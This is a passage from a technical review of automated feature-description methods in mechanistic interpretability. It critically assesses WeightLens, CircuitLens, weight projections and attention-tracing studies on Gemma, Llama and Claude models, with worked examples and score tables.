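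More surprisingly, validated tokens don't score higher than 0.63. A lone token is an unusual input, and a feature that activates on it may not activate when the token appears in a sentence. Reducing words to their dictionary forms could also lower the score if a feature responds to "preparing" but not to "prepare". In the early layers, 70 to 88 features are active on an average token, compared with 13 to 41 in the last eight layers. Ordinary sentences therefore activate an early feature more often, which lowers Clarity even for a correct description. Nobody has separated these causes, but running each validated token in a few dozen ordinary sentences would show how much testing tokens alone affects the score.

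### Reading the weights of SAE features

WeightLens depends on the fixed connections between transcoder features, so it does not work for SAEs. The direct projections can still be used, and Liu and Deng calculated two of them for SAE features. The read-side projection ranks tokens by the dot product of their embeddings with the encoder vector. The write-side projection ranks the tokens that the feature promotes, as FADE's unembedding baseline does.

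They then checked whether each ranking had a coherent theme. A feature passes if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the scores of its top 100 tokens are concentrated on a few of them. The table gives the share of features that pass all three criteria, averaged over layers.

| Model | Read side | Write side | Pattern by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.7% | 24.0% | Both highest in the first and last layers |
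| Gemma 2 9B | 25.2% | 25.6% | Both highest in the first and last layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 20.8% | Read side high early and negligible after the first third; write side near zero early and over 50% in the last layer |

The Llama result is easy to interpret as early features recognising incoming tokens and late features predicting the next one. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for its embedding and unembedding, and in the 9B model an SAE feature's encoder and decoder vectors are usually similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. The two rankings therefore share many tokens, so a coherent read-side list from a late Gemma layer may mostly reflect what the feature promotes rather than what triggers it.

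The percentages mean little on their own because they depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one chosen layer, and moving it from the 25th to the 75th percentile changes the read-side share for Gemma 2 2B from 48.8% to 2.7%. The pattern by depth is more stable, especially on the write side.

Another problem is that the third criterion is too loose on the read side. It is meant to identify features that single out a few tokens, and it uses entropy, which is highest when all 100 tokens have equal weight, at ln 100 or about 4.6052. Liu and Deng's read-side cutoffs for the Gemma models are 4.6048 and 4.6050, so a feature can pass with almost perfectly even scores. The read-side result therefore effectively depends on spelling and similarity.

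A language model's judgments mostly matched Liu and Deng's classification, but it judged only whether five listed tokens had a common meaning. Tokens can share a meaning without triggering the feature. Checking whether they trigger it requires running the read-side tokens through the model being studied, as WeightLens does. Liu and Deng report no such test, and their main experiment was on the write side.

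### What a feature does once it is active

In that experiment, Liu and Deng set a feature to zero on the passage that activates it most strongly, and measured the change in the model's score for the token that the feature should promote most. As a control, they did the same with a feature of similar decoder length that was active at the same position but had no coherent list. Zeroing the first feature changed the score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the control. The first feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

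This result is good evidence that the write-side projection does identify tokens that a feature promotes, but not about what triggers the feature, because the result would be the same whatever had activated it. Liu and Deng say this and treat the read-side lists as predictions.

Liu and Deng also found features that may mainly affect attention rather than words. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token to set how much weight each earlier token gets. A feature's decoder vector can change the query or the key in the next layer. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its simulated attention goes to ten other features. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of SAE features are query specialists, compared with 40% in Gemma 2 2B and 10% in Llama 3.1 8B.

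These figures come from a simulation in which every feature in the SAE competes for attention, whereas only a small fraction are active in any real text. The effect also appears in real passages, where removing a query specialist typically disturbed the relevant head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing a control feature.

Such a feature still has a trigger, but its list of promoted tokens may be meaningless, in which case a description based on that list would be too.

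Even a meaningful list of promoted tokens can mislead someone trying to activate the feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found features in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B that respond to a word and promote its usual continuation, such as "for" after "apologize". Text written from the description "for" would seldom activate such a feature. This probably explains why adding promoted tokens to the WeightLens descriptions lowered their Clarity in all ten layers.

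In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) recommend output-based descriptions mainly for steering, where people need to know what a feature promotes. They propose two ways to write these descriptions and find that the results are often more abstract versions of descriptions based on activating text. According to Liu and Deng, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried projecting onto the embedding but dropped it because it scored worse, even in models that use the same vectors for embedding and unembedding.

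Gur-Arieh and colleagues got their best results, on tests of a feature's inputs as well as its outputs, by combining both output-based methods with descriptions from top-activating examples. This is compatible with the WeightLens result because the starting points differ. Promoted tokens can help when the existing description is vague and the feature promotes words like those that activate it. They have less to add to a list of tokens that already activate the feature, and every unrelated word can mislead the writer of the test texts. GPT-4o mini's rewritten versions, which were supposed to state separately what activates the feature and what it promotes, recovered nearly half of the loss from adding promoted tokens.

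## Can tracing attention show which context triggers a feature?

Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed CircuitLens, the companion to WeightLens, for features that activate on one token because of other tokens. It calculates how much each earlier token contributed to an activation through attention, then gives the explainer model only the tokens that contributed most. For transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B, the resulting descriptions had an average Clarity of 0.60, compared with 0.43 for MaxAct* descriptions based on the same corpus. However, part of the gain seems to have little to do with context, and the method doesn't explain why attention picked out those tokens.

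### One token's contribution

When head *h* works at token *t*, each earlier token *s* contributes this much to feature *i*:

$$c_{h,s} = A_h(t,s)\,\bigl(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{W}_h\,\mathbf{x}_s\bigr)$$

Here $A_h(t,s)$ is the attention weight, between 0 and 1, that the head gives to *s*. The vector at *s* is $\mathbf{x}_s$, and $\mathbf{W}_h$ is a fixed matrix that turns it into the head's output. The dot product with the encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ measures how strongly this output pushes the feature towards activating. The contributions of all heads and tokens add up to the attention terms in Dunefsky and colleagues' sum.

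For the invented "minutes" feature, attention added 4 to the sum on "minutes" in "Simmer the lentils for twenty minutes". Two heads might have supplied it as follows, with their remaining attention on tokens that add nothing:

| Head | Earlier token | Attention weight | Projection onto encoder vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Simmer" | 0.6 | 6.0 | 3.60 |
| A | "lentils" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
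| B | "Simmer" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B | "twenty" | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

"Twenty" has the highest attention weight but adds little, because what head B copies from it barely affects this feature. "Simmer" contributes 3.65 in total. Without that, the sum would be 3 + 0.35 − 5 = −1.65, and the feature would be zero.

The formula credits the token that a head reads from, which may not be where the information originated. For example, "Simmer" shows that the sentence is a command, and an earlier head may already have copied that information to "lentils". If a later head reads it there, the formula credits "lentils". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of copying in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about "Aunt Sally", attention moves information about "Aunt" to "Sally", and heads at later tokens read it from "Sally".

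### From contributions to a description

CircuitLens has six steps:

1. Golimblevskaia and colleagues sample 100 passages on which the feature is active, in the main version from the whole activation range.
2. They calculate the contribution of every pair of head and token, and keep only the outliers. In the example, that would be head A with "Simmer".
3. They mask all tokens except the ones in these pairs and the one on which the feature activates. An underscore stands for one to three missing tokens, and bracketed dots stand for four or more.
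4. They cluster the passages according to which earlier features and attention heads contributed to the activation.
5. An explainer model reads the masked passages in each cluster and describes them in one sentence of fewer than 20 words.
6. It merges the cluster descriptions into one sentence of fewer than 30 words.

Masking turns the three recipe passages into "Simmer [...] «minutes»", "Bake [...] «minutes»" and "Rest [...] «minutes»". This removes the lentils, the loaf and the dough, so "cooking times in recipes" is a less natural reading. But the explainer model's description still has to specify that the verbs are commands. The model might output "a cooking verb followed by 'minutes'", which also fits "She simmered it for ten minutes", where the feature stays at zero.

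Masking works better for the feature that activates on "Paris" after "to". If "to" contributes through attention, all three passages become "to «Paris»", which clearly suggests the right description. Without masking, the explainer model would need a near miss to rule out "the word 'Paris'". The calculation gives similar information, because it estimates how much activation the feature would lose without "to".

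Tracing attention can show this only for words that occur in the passages. Suppose that a feature activates on "Paris" except after "in", because "in" makes a large negative contribution. Passages with "in Paris" would never be among the 100 passages, so tracing attention would not reveal the exception.

The instructions to the explainer model should also make descriptions more exact. They tell it to treat the masked passages as raw strings and count repeated words and punctuation before considering their meaning. If one token or pattern dominates, the model has to give it exactly. But the instructions also say that the activating token "is usually the most important signal", which is often wrong for context-dependent features.

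### Grouping passages by what contributed

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compare the sets of contributors to two passages, *P* and *Q*, by their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(P,Q) = \frac{|P\cap Q|}{|P\cup Q|}$$

If two passages have four contributors each and share three, their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups passages that are close together and marks the rest as outliers. The maximum distance between neighbours is set to 0.7, so if distance is one minus similarity, as is usual, two passages are neighbours when they share at least 30% of their combined contributors.

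This setting can split a feature with a single meaning. One feature activates on colour words, mostly when they describe clothing. At 0.7, the algorithm found one cluster for white clothes and another for green or black containers, and left passages about a grey mouse and a blue frock as outliers. At 0.8, it put all the passages in one cluster, a result Golimblevskaia and colleagues considered clearer. The final CircuitLens description mentions colour adjectives that often describe clothing, and adjectives for materials. It is hardly more specific than the MaxAct* description, "description of colors associated with clothing and objects".

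The setting can also group passages that have little in common. In two case studies, Golimblevskaia and colleagues found three earlier features that contributed to nearly every passage they examined and were hard to interpret. If two passages have six contributors each and share only those three, their similarity is 3/9, or 0.33, which is enough to make them neighbours.

The average number of clusters per feature was 1.05 in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. Layer 0 has mainly token-based features, so we would expect one cluster per feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues take layer 7's average as clear evidence of polysemanticity, although the colour feature shows that clusters are not always separate meanings. Layer 12 had the most features whose passages were all outliers.

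When a feature has several meanings, merging the cluster descriptions into one may lose some of the distinctions that clustering found. A description of fewer than 30 words that covers an average of 4.5 clusters has only six or seven words for each. PRISM avoids this by keeping its descriptions separate.

### A feature for things already mentioned

Feature 619 in layer 12 (L12F619) is the clearest example of what masking can reveal. The things it activates on have something in common within each cluster, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues saw no general pattern in the activations alone. When they kept only the tokens that contributed most through attention, they saw that each thing either had been explicitly mentioned earlier or came with a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter".

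The feature thus seems to respond when a text refers back to something. In an invented example, it might activate on "committee" in "The committee met again" but not in "A committee met in June". The standard procedure would make this pattern hard to find, because it marks the nouns and "the" is easy to overlook.

This can't be the whole trigger. On average, only about 6 of this transcoder's 16,000 features are active on a token, so an average feature activates on about one token in 2,700. "The" is roughly one word in twenty in ordinary English. Unless L12F619 is far more active than average, it must stay at zero on most nouns that follow "the". The subject matter of each cluster is probably part of the trigger too, so text written from a description like "things already mentioned" might well not activate the feature.

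### Using what the model writes next

CircuitLens can also trace how a feature affects the model's output. The model continues each passage from the activating token, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues calculate how much the feature contributed to the score of each new token. They then add the tokens the feature influenced to the masked passage.

Their example is L21F91, which activates on "on" and on certain verbs. A description based on these words would be of little use, since most sentences with "on" presumably don't activate it. The feature mainly makes the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". One passage ends with work that "shall be conducted on", and the model continues with "the basis of". The masked version is "[...] work [...] conducted on the basis [...]".

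The continuation also indirectly describes the trigger, because the model writes "the basis of" only where the preceding words make it likely. Someone who writes a sentence with "on the basis of" will probably put the feature's "on" in the right kind of context, even without knowing what that context is. This may be why output tracing did not lower Clarity, whereas adding promoted tokens to WeightLens descriptions did. Those tokens came from the weights alone, without any sentence around them.

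Average Clarity rose only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62. Faithfulness, which measures a feature's effect on the output, did not rise and averaged about 0.03. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low Faithfulness score to redundancy in the model, which means that changing a single transcoder feature rarely has a large effect.

### How much the scores improve

The scores below are averages over ten layers of Gemma 2 2B. "Large" means passages from the top of the activation range, taken from the corpus of 2.3 billion tokens. "Small" means passages from the whole range, taken from the corpus of 24 million tokens.

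| Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, large | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| CircuitLens with output tracing, large | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| CircuitLens, small | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| CircuitLens with output tracing, small | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| MaxAct* | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The fairest comparison is between the first row and MaxAct*, because both use the large corpus and the strongest passages. CircuitLens scored higher on Clarity in all ten layers, by 0.07 to 0.31. Purity hardly changed, so the descriptions were better at naming something that activates the feature but no better at covering everything that does.

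It is less clear that tracing caused the improvement. CircuitLens has one of its two largest leads at layer 0 (0.80 against 0.49), where features mostly respond to single tokens and have almost no earlier components to trace, so something else must have helped there. CircuitLens also uses different instructions and probably more passages (100 instead of 15). Masking may also help with token-based features by removing irrelevant text. If a feature activates on "river", masked passages contain little besides "river", while full sentences might lead the explainer model to write "water management". A control with the same instructions but randomly chosen tokens left unmasked would separate these effects from tracing.

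The features in layers 4, 10, 15 and 23 may also be unusually easy, because the baselines score almost the same there as in the WeightLens comparison. Without those layers and layer 0, CircuitLens averages 0.49 and MaxAct* 0.37. This lead of 0.12 is smaller, but with about 250 features per layer it is still much too large to be due to chance. In layer 12, where features depend heavily on context, Clarity rose only from 0.17 to 0.27.

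Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that circuit-based methods leave far fewer features with extremely low Clarity than activation-based methods do. This is a better sign than a higher average, because descriptions that omit the trigger should score very low. However, they present the distributions as smoothed curves for each layer, which don't show how many features are affected. If the claim also holds for the small corpus, CircuitLens must also have fewer very good descriptions there, because its average is slightly below that of MaxAct*.

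They call the small-corpus results competitive. This is reasonable for Clarity, given that the corpus has about 1% as much text, but untrue of the other two scores, which are about 0.18 lower than those of MaxAct*. Adding WeightLens tokens to the version with output tracing raised its Clarity to 0.51.

Researchers need to run the model over the small corpus and store all the activations only once, which takes about 5 hours on one A100 GPU. Tracing and clustering take about 8 hours per 1,000 features. Output tracing adds 4 hours for five new tokens, or an estimated 12 for fifteen. Tracing and clustering the roughly 426,000 features in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B's transcoders would take about 3,400 hours. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, a million features would cost $8,000 before any calls to the explainer model, or 40 times what Paulo and colleagues paid for the standard procedure.

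The group that built CircuitLens, which shares members with the FADE team, also produced the evidence for it and chose the features, the baselines and the test writer. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, since lenient judging can't raise a Clarity score. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes both WeightLens and CircuitLens, but no outside group appears to have published a test of either.

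### Why the head attended there

CircuitLens takes the attention weights as given. In the example, it shows that "Simmer" contributed 3.6 through head A, but not why head A gave "Simmer" a weight of 0.6, even though the reason can be part of the trigger.

Kamath and colleagues found a case where attention is the most important part. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and in another version whether it is red. A feature for plausible properties of things was active only in the first version, and one for discordant statements only in the second. Both features received strong input from "banana", and the earlier features that supplied this input did not explain why each was active in only one version. The two versions used different attention heads, with one group attending to "banana" when the color matches and the other when it doesn't.

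If CircuitLens traced the first of these features, a masked passage might read "banana _ «yellow»". This shows the right words, but not that the feature is triggered by their agreement. An explainer model could guess this if it has learned that bananas are yellow, but it would have more trouble with a fact it hasn't learned.

To find the reason, Kamath and colleagues split up the attention score, the number from which a head calculates its attention weight. If SAE features make up the vectors at both tokens, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

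$$\text{score}_h(t,s) = \sum_j\sum_k f_j(t)\,f_k(s)\,\bigl(\mathbf{d}_j^{\top}\mathbf{M}_h\,\mathbf{d}_k\bigr) + \text{other terms}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{M}_h$ is fixed for each head, and the other terms cover constants and whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Suppose a first-name feature has activation 2 on "Sally", a title feature has activation 3 on "Aunt", and the product in brackets is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 to the score. In the real model, a pairing of this kind was the main reason heads at "Sally" attended to "Aunt". "Aunt" therefore influences "Sally" partly because "Sally" is a first name, which the contribution of "Aunt" alone would not show.

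In the banana example, pairs of yellow and banana features raised the scores of the first group of heads and lowered those of the second. Kamath and colleagues tested this by strengthening a red feature and weakening a yellow one in the heads' input at the color word. The first group then attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

The method explains attention scores better than attention weights. The weights a head gives to all tokens add up to 1, so a token can receive more attention just because another token has a lower score. Kamath and colleagues can find such effects only by manual inspection. Their results are also case studies of single prompts, so nobody knows how much the method would improve descriptions across thousands of features.

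A more basic difficulty is that the explanation consists of features, which people understand through their descriptions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) explains one head's attention partly by features with descriptions such as "tokens related to large quantities". The explanation of the attention is only as precise as that description, which may be as loose as "belt".

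Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid relying on feature descriptions by starting from a concept they choose. They compare how a head's vectors interact when two tokens match on the concept and when they don't, to find the part of the vectors that carries the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, they applied this to heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list, such as the fruits. Swapping that part between two items moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other, so these heads also use something else. The researcher has to know what to look for, so the method is better suited to checking a proposed trigger than to finding one. It could test, for instance, whether head A attends to "Simmer" because it is a command.

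*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) writes a head's computation as a weighted sum of templates, in which one feature must appear somewhere before another. This form suits triggers like "Tom" after "Hello", though the templates are themselves made of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) identifies the few earlier contributions that cause a head to attend to a particular token, then does the same for the components that produced those contributions. This could help in the "lentils" example, where the information had passed through another token.

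Most of this work concerns features other than the transcoder features that CircuitLens describes. The formula for one token's contribution should also work for residual-stream SAEs, because their encoder vectors read the same stream. Clustering is harder without the fixed connections between transcoder features, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest estimating each SAE feature's influence from gradients. Kamath and colleagues already do this between neighbouring layers, but warn that the results may apply only to the prompt analysed.

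Some of these tools are now public. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a system by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that replaces Qwen3 1.7B's attention layers with sparse attention features and its MLP layers with transcoders. For each attention feature in a traced prompt, the site lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one token to another. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, which introduced these attention features, reports that they are as interpretable as SAE features. That result comes from automated interpretability scores, so it doesn't show that text written from a feature's description would activate the feature.
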